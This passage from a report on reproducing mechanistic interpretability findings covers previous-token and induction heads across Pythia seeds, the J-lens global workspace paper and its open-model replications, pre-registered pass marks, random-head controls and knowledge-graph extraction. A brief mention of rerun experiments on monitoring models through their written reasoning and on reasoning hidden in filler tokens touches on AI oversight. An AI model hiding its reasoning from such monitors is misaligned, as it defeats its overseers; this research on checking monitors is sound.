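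It is also unclear which parts of a finding should hold in another model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so if head 9 in layer 9 copies names in one model, there is no reason to expect the head with the same number to do so in a model trained from a different seed. Trott proposes five ways components of two models might correspond and tests two of them on previous-token heads.

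| Axis | Question | Trott's result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the components do the same job? | Not tested |
| Developmental | Do they appear at the same point in training? | Very similar |
| Positional | Do they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? | Limited similarity |
| Relational | Do they work with the same kinds of component? | Not tested |
| Configurational | Do they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or internal values? | Not tested |

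He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random seeds, and gave them sentences from ten English stories. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. In all four model sizes, the highest score of any head in a model began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. The rise started slightly earlier in larger models and reached higher peaks. The heads' positions were less predictable. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

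Trott also correlated the models' training curves and found an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The shared timing of the rise is more informative. The test was also easy, as Trott acknowledges, because the models shared their training data and the behaviour was very simple. He measured only where the heads attended and did not intervene on them, so his results do not show that the heads have the same function.

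### Circuits across training and size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used interventions to follow the circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks through training. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

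Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a Name Mover, a head that copies names, after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads took over. A correct description of this head at 10 billion tokens would therefore have been wrong by 50 billion, so an old analysis of a model that is still being trained may no longer hold.

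The algorithm was more stable than the set of heads that carried it out. For each step of the IOI account, Tigges and colleagues ablated the class of heads thought to perform it and divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have contributed to the step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed steady even as the heads in it changed. This shows that the models kept using the algorithm, but they may also have used other mechanisms, since at a ratio of 50% other components could account for half the effect.

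The larger Pythia models also scored well on these measures. Their circuits had Duplicate Token heads, which the Pythia-160M circuit lacked. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right name, but heads of the same type in Pythia helped because they mainly lowered the score of the wrong name. The harmful effect is therefore not a general part of the IOI account, even though the heads in both models meet the same functional definition.

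Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the best candidates for a finding that holds across models. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its score as the next token. Trott cites studies by Olsson and colleagues, among others, that found these heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training. The studies always found them working with a head that attends to the previous token. Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads emerge in most of their models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, in line with the earlier work. Trott suggests that they recur because detecting repetition is so useful for predicting text. Researchers still disagree about how much these heads contribute to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

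Other findings have transferred less well, including the head roles that Wang and colleagues looked for in GPT-2 medium and the unified account of group multiplication, which gave a useful guarantee for only about half the networks. The Pythia evidence comes from one model family and from tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

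### Attribution graphs and introspection in Claude

When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can test general claims on other models but can't test claims about that model itself. Three lines of work by Anthropic have this problem.

In 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the graph showed features for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". Readers can explore the published graphs, but they can't generate new ones for Haiku or repeat the interventions. Anthropic later helped release circuit-tracer, an open-source library that generates such graphs for open models. Its demonstrations include the Dallas example in Gemma 2 2B, where a Texas step also appears. This supports the idea that models can answer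 such questions in two steps, but a different result in Gemma would not have counted against the claim about Haiku.

The second line of work is on introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a model's internal values and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then identified it correctly. In Claude Opus 4.1, injections about two-thirds of the way through the layers worked best. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a success rate of about 20% for Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false positives.

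Outsiders cannot check the 20% figure because they have no access to Claude's internal values. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the main finding in an open model, Qwen-32B, with a stricter design. The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so the injection could not directly affect the later answer. The model usually denied noticing anything in its written answers, but the injection changed the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Two larger models also showed signs of introspection. In all three, the signal weakened in the final layers, which may be why it rarely affected the written answer. The researchers could see this because they had the weights, and they have released their code and samples.

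The finding therefore seems to hold in open models in some form, but its interpretation is unsettled. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Lederman and Mahowald also repeated concept injection in open models. They asked whether a steered model detects an injected thought or just notices that the text it has read looks unlikely given the steering. The paper also reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. This shows that a model can learn the skill, but it is weaker evidence that the model had the skill before fine-tuning.

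### The global workspace paper

The most detailed case comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 6, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them. They compare this to the global workspace theory of consciousness in neuroscience, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

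To find these representations, they introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, then averages the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

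The matrix $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token, so the lens gives a ranked list of tokens that the internal state tends to make the model output, now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the older logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues call the states that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space.

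*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that the J-space affects flexible reasoning but not routine processing. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. In their *External commentary* on it, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which the original researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude answered "French" when asked for the language, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

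Anthropic released the code and a set of synthetic test prompts, but no model weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, offers the lens for open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Outsiders can therefore run the method on open models but cannot repeat the experiments on Sonnet.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, worked from an advance draft. With two junior researchers, he fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. Nanda's part of the commentary says that the core claims replicated, but gives mixed results for the individual experiments:

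| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping concepts to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because his test accepted only one answer |
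| Factual recall in several steps | An effect, but with another likely explanation |
| Planning a line of poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

In factual recall, changing a model's answer by intervening on it is not enough to show how the model reached that answer. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model first works out "France" and then uses it to find "Paris", replacing "France" in the middle layers should change the answer more than replacing "Paris" there. This happened in Sonnet, but in Qwen replacing the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and that the directions for France and Paris overlap, so replacing one partly replaces the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Qwen took the intermediate step.

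Nanda says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but they could be given for almost any negative result. His experiments are good evidence that the J-lens finds something meaningful in another large model. They are less useful for deciding which of the paper's detailed claims generalize, and Nanda doubts that all of them do.

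A smaller project, *JLence*, tested the method on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using new code based on a blog post's description. Its author counts five of six findings as reproduced. That count is generous, because one of the five is a check that the code works and another is a set of conversations that the author calls anecdotal. The separation between flexible and routine processing did not reproduce. In Gemma 2 9B, the swap from Spanish to French changed the model's answer about the language but also made it continue the passage in French.

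*JLence* also removed 40 J-space directions from the 9-billion-parameter model and compared the damage with that from removing random directions:

| Directions removed | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in routine abilities |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

*JLence* concludes that the effect was not selective, because removing J-space directions and removing random directions hurt reasoning about equally. But removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning twice as much as routine abilities, while removing random directions did the reverse. That pattern is closer to Gurnee and colleagues' claim than *JLence* acknowledges. The language swap failed more clearly. *JLence* suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models, but the project also built its J-space differently from Gurnee and colleagues, so model size may not be the reason.

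Two other studies offer partial support. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed the lens direction for a concept in the prompt from three open models, which then kept 61% to 72% of their previously correct answers. Removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer. This is good evidence that the direction matters, although the models often answered correctly without it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the J-lens and the logit lens on Minerva-7B to find cases where the right answer was present internally but suppressed in the output. The J-lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21, with a cut-off of 10th place for the right word. In the four extra cases, the J-lens ranked the word 8th or 9th and the logit lens ranked it 17th to 21st, so a looser cut-off would have caught them with either lens.

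### Why an open substitute is not enough

None of these experiments reproduces or replicates the Sonnet results, because they all used other models. They test generalisation, even if the researchers call it something else. Such tests are needed to support the claim that language models in general have something like a workspace, but they cannot confirm that a particular concept was active in Sonnet during a particular safety test.

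Testing a substitute model can also leave errors in the original analysis undetected. Suppose Anthropic's analysis of Sonnet contained a bug that created a false effect. An outsider who found no such effect in Qwen would probably blame the difference between the models. Finding the effect in Qwen would support the Sonnet result only to the extent that the two models work alike, which is itself in question.

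Open tools solve part of the problem by letting outsiders check the method. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes code that produced lens directions for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine similarity of 0.9984 to those of an already public lens. It also explains details that can distort a lens, such as including the last token of each prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic can make the same comparison for Sonnet. If a company ran its main experiments on an open model as well as its own, outsiders could at least reproduce the open-model experiments exactly.

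Large open models also require expensive hardware. Nanda needed about an hour on eight H200 GPUs to fit a rough lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Researchers who lack the hardware can use NNsight, a software library for reading and changing internal values, to send experiments to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that runs open models on its own servers. NDIF does not provide access to closed models. A company could offer a similar service for its closed model without handing over the weights, although it would have to limit how much internal data users could extract.

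Outsiders can also propose experiments for the company to run. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that the draft paper had not shown whether concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-none way, as the theory predicts for conscious access in people. Anthropic added an analysis of ambiguous prompts, which showed early layers representing the ambiguity and later layers quickly settling on one interpretation. Sceptics could therefore choose a test that could have contradicted the paper, but they still had to trust Anthropic to run and report it. An outside evaluator with access to the weights could reproduce the result, but other researchers would have to trust the evaluator unless it could publish enough code and data for them to check the work.

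Such access is most useful while the company still runs the model. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can repeat the IOI experiments years later, but a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, in July 2025, so outsiders can no longer even compare its outputs with the published account. Anthropic has said it will keep the weights of its publicly released models, so it could still rerun the experiments. Retirement matters less if mechanisms recur in later models. If they mostly don't, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", as Olah and colleagues put it in a line that Trott quotes.

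## Which practices make a claim checkable?

An outsider who has a model's weights still needs to know what the researchers did with them, what result they expected and what they compared the actual result with. Some practices for providing this information take almost no effort, while others require training hundreds of networks. They also guard against different mistakes. For example, a team can release all its data and code and still have picked its threshold after seeing the result.

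### What to release

Lan and colleagues illustrate the value of released materials with an invented audit. A model labels patients' descriptions of their symptoms as urgent or not, and researchers claim to have found the components that detect a heart attack. The auditors record the model checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and exact evaluation set so that they can interpret any difference in their own results. They repeat the patching on new prompts and get similar effects. The claim fails only when they rescore the runs, which they could not have done from a chart of probabilities alone. The researchers had measured the probability of "urgent", but several components that looked important on that measure barely affect the gap between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", or even reduce it.

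For the IOI claim about GPT-2 small, a full release would look like this:

| What to release | For the IOI claim | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Weights revision | The exact model file and tokenizer, with a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) | Blaming the claim for a change in the file |
| Prompts | Every test sentence, and the three-name sentences behind the averages | Ablating with different averages, which removes different information |
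| Code | The scripts that gave 3.56 and 0.46, with library versions | Missing a setting that the paper doesn't mention |
| Raw scores | Both names' logits on every sentence, for the model and the circuit | Overlooking errors that cancel in an average |
| Excluded cases | Heads and circuits the researchers tried and dropped, and checks they skipped | Taking the best of many attempts for the only one |
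| Runnable walkthrough | A notebook that goes from one sentence to one head's patching score, then to the circuit's faithfulness | Intervening at the wrong place or token |

Wang and colleagues followed many of these practices. They released code, described their templates and names, listed checks they had skipped, and reported that their circuit failed the completeness search.

Raw scores matter because the gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the full model is a difference between two averages. The circuit could be 0.46 too low on every sentence, or 2.0 too low on 60% of sentences and 1.85 too high on the rest. Faithfulness would be the same in both cases, but in the second the circuit would be a poor account of what happens on any single sentence.

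These scores, two logits per sentence for the model and two for the circuit, take up about 1.6 megabytes for 100,000 sentences. The residual stream at every layer would take about 64 gigabytes, assuming 16 tokens per sentence, but anyone with GPT-2 small can regenerate it. Outsiders can't regenerate anything for a closed model, so they can reanalyse only the scores the company releases.

The larger burden is the time it takes to make code run on someone else's computer. Most of the evidence that this effort is worthwhile comes from cases where somebody left something out, such as the unreported limit of 20 examples that MechEvalAgent found. Releasing materials makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them. The first two teams in the group-multiplication dispute could both have published every file and still been wrong about the algorithm.

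### Setting the pass mark first

Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis, the test and the passing threshold before seeing the result. It stops researchers from changing the threshold or quietly weakening the claim afterwards.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks, or "bars", for a complete account of a small transformer. The network has about 104,000 parameters and reads sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position it reports the current symbol, the number of brackets still open, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. McCann also retrained the network from four other seeds, keeping the original input and output weights, and checked whether the account carried over.

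| Bar | What it compares | Pass mark | Original network | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs with the correct answers (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four pass |
| Parametric | Weights with the specification (squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Causal | Predicted with measured patching effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
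| Predictive | Predicted with measured ablation losses (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original network narrowly misses one of the four bars, and McCann calls its apparent passes on the other three trivial. The specification is the trained network itself with a label on each part, so the weights match automatically. The causal and predictive bars use integrated gradients, starting from each component's average value. The prediction then equals the effect of mean ablation by a mathematical identity, so any network would pass. Only the behavioural bar really tests the original network, and it compares outputs with correct answers, so even a pass would not have supported the proposed mechanism.

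The retrained networks could fail the other bars, and did. The causal and predictive bars use the same measurement in this comparison, so failing both counts as one failure. The result is evidence that a component's role in one network does not predict its effect in another, but it does not refute the description of the original network.

McCann calls the pass marks pre-registered, but several parts of the plan changed. The original plan predicted patching effects from the slope at a single point, as EAP does. Across five networks, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to +0.59, far below the pass mark. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which guaranteed a pass. McCann also replaced a hand-written program with the trained network as the specification, changed the penalty on the weights, and cut the sample from 100 million to 10 million. McCann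 explains each change, yet describes the new penalty as "the project's one deviation" from the plan. Readers can check for such changes themselves when a dated copy of the plan is public.

The numerical bars still let readers see that the result missed the behavioural bar by 74%, which a phrase like "closely matches the algorithm" would have hidden. McCann also deliberately damaged the network by averaging the output weights for neighbouring bracket depths, and the behavioural score became nearly a thousand times worse. The bar can therefore detect at least one kind of broken network.

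The failures across seeds led McCann to hypothesize that networks trained from different seeds hold similar information in rotated coordinates. McCann tested this on nine Pythia-70M models. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed most layers of another very badly, but explained 85% to 99% of the variance after a rotation fitted on a single batch of text. McCann could not distinguish these rotations from random ones, but also found that matched features from different models' SAEs have an average cosine similarity above 0.9 at intermediate layers. These two results are hard to reconcile, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave most vectors almost perpendicular to where they started. The hypothesis needs an independent test, which the original thresholds don't provide.

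### Blind tests on new models

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, combines a registered prediction with tests on networks that played no part in forming it. The procedure is called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

1. Derive a measurable prediction from the mechanism, register it, and only then generate the test data.
2. Change the weights or hold internal values fixed, use controls, and check how the effect varies with the strength of the intervention.
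3. Test the claim under new conditions without retuning any settings.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, an early type of recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The claim concerned internal dimensions that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the prediction ranked a positive case above a negative one 97% of the time. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of the cases it flagged were positive, and it flagged 92.0% of all positive cases. The intervention broke the mechanism in all 393 trials. The claim also held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale.

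Even with no failures in 160 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.9% at 95% confidence. Bugaud's thresholds rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. This is the most reassuring result because it shows that the procedure can reject a claim, but it is less reassuring if the candidates were weak and therefore easy to reject.

Training 300 small recurrent networks takes little compute, but training 300 large language models to test one claim is impractical. Researchers studying a single model can instead hold back some prompts and test the claim on those. This checks whether the claim holds for new inputs, but not whether it holds for new models.

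A plan should also fix the amount of data. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of tests that is always enough for the average to fall within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, $n$ is 738 tests, and halving the margin quadruples that number. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues that a team can use a pilot study to predict how many tests it will need to certify a mechanistic claim, then register that number with the claim, as researchers do for clinical trials.

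The formula assumes that researchers choose $n$ beforehand. If they check the average after every batch and stop when it passes, they will accept too many false claims. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides statistical guarantees that hold even with repeated checks. The method samples inputs and interventions, scores the results, and estimates the average score. In tests on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and on image networks, the data did not support some apparent differences between methods, and the results depended on which interventions were sampled. The guarantee covers only the population of inputs and interventions being sampled, so the plan has to define that population.

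### Comparing a circuit with random heads

When researchers ablate a group of attention heads and performance falls, removing any other heads in the same numbers from those layers might have had the same effect. A random control tests this by ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, in each layer.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used random-head controls to test induction heads. Each test sequence contained a random pair of tokens, A and B, then filler, then A again, and the model had to produce B. In OLMoE, a model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time, ablating four heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 0%. Ablating four random heads in the same layers lowered it to 1.3%, which is 73% of that drop. Xu suggests that those layers contain many similar heads. That may be true, but the control result makes the evidence for these four in particular much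 weaker than the fall to 0% alone would indicate.

A single random set can also mislead. In Pythia 1B, Xu selected 11 heads whose ablation lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0%. One random set of 11 heads in the same layers gave these results alongside eight more:

| Heads ablated in Pythia 1B | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 4.05% |
| The 11 selected heads | 0% |
| Original random set | 36.05% |
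| Eight further random sets | 8.02% on average, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30% |

Removing the original random set made the model about nine times as accurate. Xu ablated several suspected heads on their own and also tried leaving them out of the random set, but could not find a consistent cause. Comparing the selected heads with only this set gives a difference of 36 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the average of the other eight sets and 4 for the unmodified model. The choice of random seed could therefore make the circuit look far more important than it is.

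Xu recommends at least five random seeds when the control has a large or unexpected effect. Five sets show roughly how much the control varies, but a formal test needs more. If $N$ is the number of random sets and $k$ of them do at least as much damage as the circuit, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}$$

In Pythia 1B, none of the nine random sets brought accuracy down to 0%, so $p$ is 1/10. Getting $p$ down to 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets, and each set needs only another pass over the test prompts.

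Accuracy was also an awkward measure of damage here, because it had little room to fall from a baseline of 4%. The logit of the correct token would be more informative. A researcher might also match the random heads to the chosen ones by output size, since removing a head that writes a lot into the residual stream may do more damage whatever its role. Even a well-matched control shows only that the chosen heads matter more than the random ones, not that they work as described.

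### Do papers state their assumptions?

A measured effect supports a particular mechanism only under certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. For example, patching an attention head might change the model's answer from "Mary" to "Anna". This supports the claim that the head normally carries the name, but only if the patch did not activate a dormant pathway.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper on four questions.

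| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and state its basis? | 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, and 8 implied one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section for them, 6 discussed them partly, and 4 did not state them |
| Is there a test that could count against the claim? | None had a full test, 3 had a sensitivity analysis, and 7 had neither |
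| Does a score such as faithfulness stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov's team on misleading patches. Lin and Liu conclude that researchers make this separation only when it is the subject of their work.

The audit's coding is open to question. For example, it records no test in the IOI paper that could have counted against the paper's findings. But Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, which Lin and Liu list among the assumptions behind activation patching, and reported that it failed. The audit also gives the number of patched heads as 10, while the published circuit has 26.

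Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who also found no sections dedicated to assumptions. This adds very little because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't contain a section of the main text. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was not far above chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.26). Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because papers should state assumptions clearly enough for coders to find them. Unclear coding rules could equally explain the low agreement.

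Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not claim to estimate how common the problem is. Their sample can show that well-known papers lack such a section, but not that most papers do. The argument for including one does not really depend on the sample, because any causal conclusion rests on assumptions, and readers can only challenge the ones they can identify. Whether disclosure would improve the research is untested. The closest evidence comes from cases where later work exposed an unstated assumption, such as when Makelov's team found dormant pathways.

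Lin and Liu want authors to state whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They also want authors to number their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would be that it includes every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel pathway, and that logit difference captures the behaviour. Such a section would take a page or less. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could fill it with stock phrases. That would be harder if authors had to name a specific result that would refute each assumption.

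### Networks with a known answer

Researchers usually can't tell whether a method found the right circuit because nobody knows what the right circuit is. They can test the method on networks whose circuits are known. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which component carries out each step. InterpBench provides 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Lan and colleagues recommend that a method recover the mechanism in such networks before anyone trusts it on a model whose mechanism is unknown.

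Suppose a known circuit has 20 edges and a method returns 25, of which 15 are correct. The method has found 75% of the circuit, and 40% of the edges it returned are wrong. A faithfulness score could not give either number. Known networks can also provide the control that the group-multiplication dispute initially lacked. A researcher could write two programs that solve the same task in different ways, compile each into a network, and check whether a proposed test tells them apart. If both networks pass, the test can't identify which algorithm a trained network uses.

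A method that works on these networks may still fail on language models. A compiled network does what its programmer wrote, in a layout that training might never produce. Trained networks may have backup heads, spread one step over many components, or combine several ways of doing the same task. The ranking of interpretability methods can also reverse between artificial data and real models, as it did for TopK and standard SAEs. Succeeding on a simple known circuit is therefore a minimum requirement for a method, and failing to do so is strong evidence against it.

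MIB, a benchmark from 2025, compares methods for finding circuits and for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. It tests them on shared tasks and prompts, which guards against each team choosing the task or metric on which its own method looks best. It also keeps some test data private so that researchers can't tune their methods to it. For an ordinary trained model, though, nobody knows the correct circuit, so a leaderboard can show which method scores higher under the agreed metric, but not whether its circuit is the one the model uses. Researchers can also come to favour methods that suit the metric.

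### Checking claims after publication

Even when a claim comes with good materials and controls, someone still has to check it, and journals rarely publish small corrections or failed reruns. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, partial results and criticism at any time. It would credit them for each contribution, so that checking other people's results could count towards a career.

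The platform would also track what each claim depends on. For IOI, the claim that certain heads copy names depends on the test of their weights, while the claim that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's score depends on mean ablation and logit difference. If someone showed that mean ablation was unsuitable here, the platform could flag the 87% figure without flagging the copying claim. An ordinary citation points to the whole paper, so it can't separate the two claims.

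Lan and colleagues give an example of a result that gets lost. A researcher reported in a comment on an online forum that they had retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, and they were unsure how to interpret the numbers. A reader of the paper would probably never see the comment, and anyone who finds it may not learn whether somebody later answered the question.

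The platform was only a proposal when Lan and colleagues published it, and they concede that it depends on users they have not yet attracted. They suggest using votes, verified experts and AI agents to sort contributions, with optional numerical estimates of how likely each claim is to be true. Votes may reward popular claims, and a numerical estimate can look more precise than the evidence justifies. A shared database would also need consistent terms, but Lan and colleagues call an exact repeat of a study a replication and a varied one a reproduction, the reverse of the National Academies' usage.

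Second Look Research began by repeating experiments rather than building a platform. In summer 2026, it ran a fellowship in which researchers repeated published AI safety experiments. Some code was missing, and some parameters differed from those in the papers. Once the researchers had a working version, adding a new model often took a single command, and the group expects most such reruns to cost between nothing and $5,000. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering. The group planned to try regular reruns on new models in the autumn, with one part-time undergraduate.

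The fellowship's highlighted examples test claims about behaviour, not about particular components or features. One found that earlier results on whether an observer can monitor a model through its written reasoning still held for newer models such as GPT-5.5. Another tracks how well models use meaningless filler tokens to do extra reasoning. A separate problem with rerunning old experiments on new models is that a model may have been trained on the paper and recognise the test.

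*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a post on a personal blog, is a replication of work on internals from outside the fellowship. It tests directions associated with emotions in an open model with 8 billion parameters and compares the results with those for Claude. The matching direction ranked first for 9 of 12 emotions (the pass mark was 8), and its average rank was 1.33 (the pass mark was 3). Guessing would give about one correct match and an average rank of 6.5. The stated pass marks make the result easy to check, although it concerns whether the finding generalises to another model.

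### Are standards premature?

Researchers can be asked to release prompts and raw scores before the field agrees on what makes a circuit complete. If the definition changes later, others can apply the new one to the released data. Some researchers think the field is too young for standards, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. This is a good reason not to set a compulsory faithfulness threshold. A journal that required 90%, for example, would favour whichever ablation method gave the highest score.

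Lan and colleagues answer the objection by asking for guidelines that can be revised. They point to biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. That standard covers what others need to interpret and repeat an experiment, and lets them draw their own conclusions. Lan and colleagues also expect guidelines for general approaches such as activation patching to outlast particular tools.

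Standards could still restrict exploration. A researcher looking through a new model's features doesn't yet have a hypothesis to register, and some of the best findings are surprises. Pre-registration makes more sense later, when researchers test a surprising finding on new prompts or models. McCann's rotation hypothesis came out of a failed prediction, and nothing in the plan prevented McCann from pursuing it. The problem is when a paper presents an exploratory finding as though it had passed a test set in advance. Reviewers can reduce the burden by asking for strict tests only when a paper makes a strong causal claim or someone wants to use its findings in a safety decision.

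The hardest objection comes from people who care mainly about whether a method works. If steering a model makes it safer, they may see no need to check the explanation. Lan and colleagues reply that "works" also needs a definition, a benchmark and evidence that the benchmark resembles real use. This partly answers the objection, since practical claims also need held-out tests and strong baselines. But a steering method could pass those tests without a correct account of the mechanism, just as edits to a model's facts succeeded in layers that causal tracing had not identified. Practical success may be enough for a product that only needs steering, but an auditor who takes an inactive component as a sign of safety needs the explanation to be right.

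## How do these claims differ from those in a knowledge graph built from text?

An auditor who can't repeat every experiment may want to look up other researchers' findings in a knowledge graph, which stores statements as triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Paris, capital of, France). People write some knowledge graphs by hand, but software now extracts many from text. Triples can also express mechanistic claims, as in (Name Mover heads, copy, names). Researchers usually check an extracted triple by comparing it with a text, whereas they check a mechanistic claim by changing a network.

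### From a sentence to a triple

Older extraction systems chain separate programs that find the entities, work out what words like "it" refer to, and identify the relations. Errors spread from one program to the next (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *GraphMERT*). Newer systems use a language model for most of the work. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models three sentences at a time, with the previous three as context. The models had to replace phrases like "this association" with a description of the two things the text connected, so that each triple made sense on its own.

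A system might process this one-sentence summary of the original IOI result: "On IOI sentences, a circuit of 26 heads keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when we mean-ablate its other heads."

1. Find the entities. These include "circuit of 26 heads", "GPT-2 small" and "IOI".
2. Resolve references. "Its other heads" means the other heads of GPT-2 small.
3. Extract a relation. The system decides that the circuit "performs" IOI.
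4. Merge names. "IOI" and "indirect object identification" become one entity.
5. Record the source, ideally down to the sentence.

The result is (26-head circuit, performs, indirect object identification). Most of what a researcher would need to test the claim has disappeared:

| Detail | In the sentence | In the triple |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Missing |
| Inputs | IOI sentences | Only the name of the task |
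| Intervention | Mean ablation of the other heads | Missing |
| Metric | Logit difference | Missing |
| Effect size | 87% | Missing |

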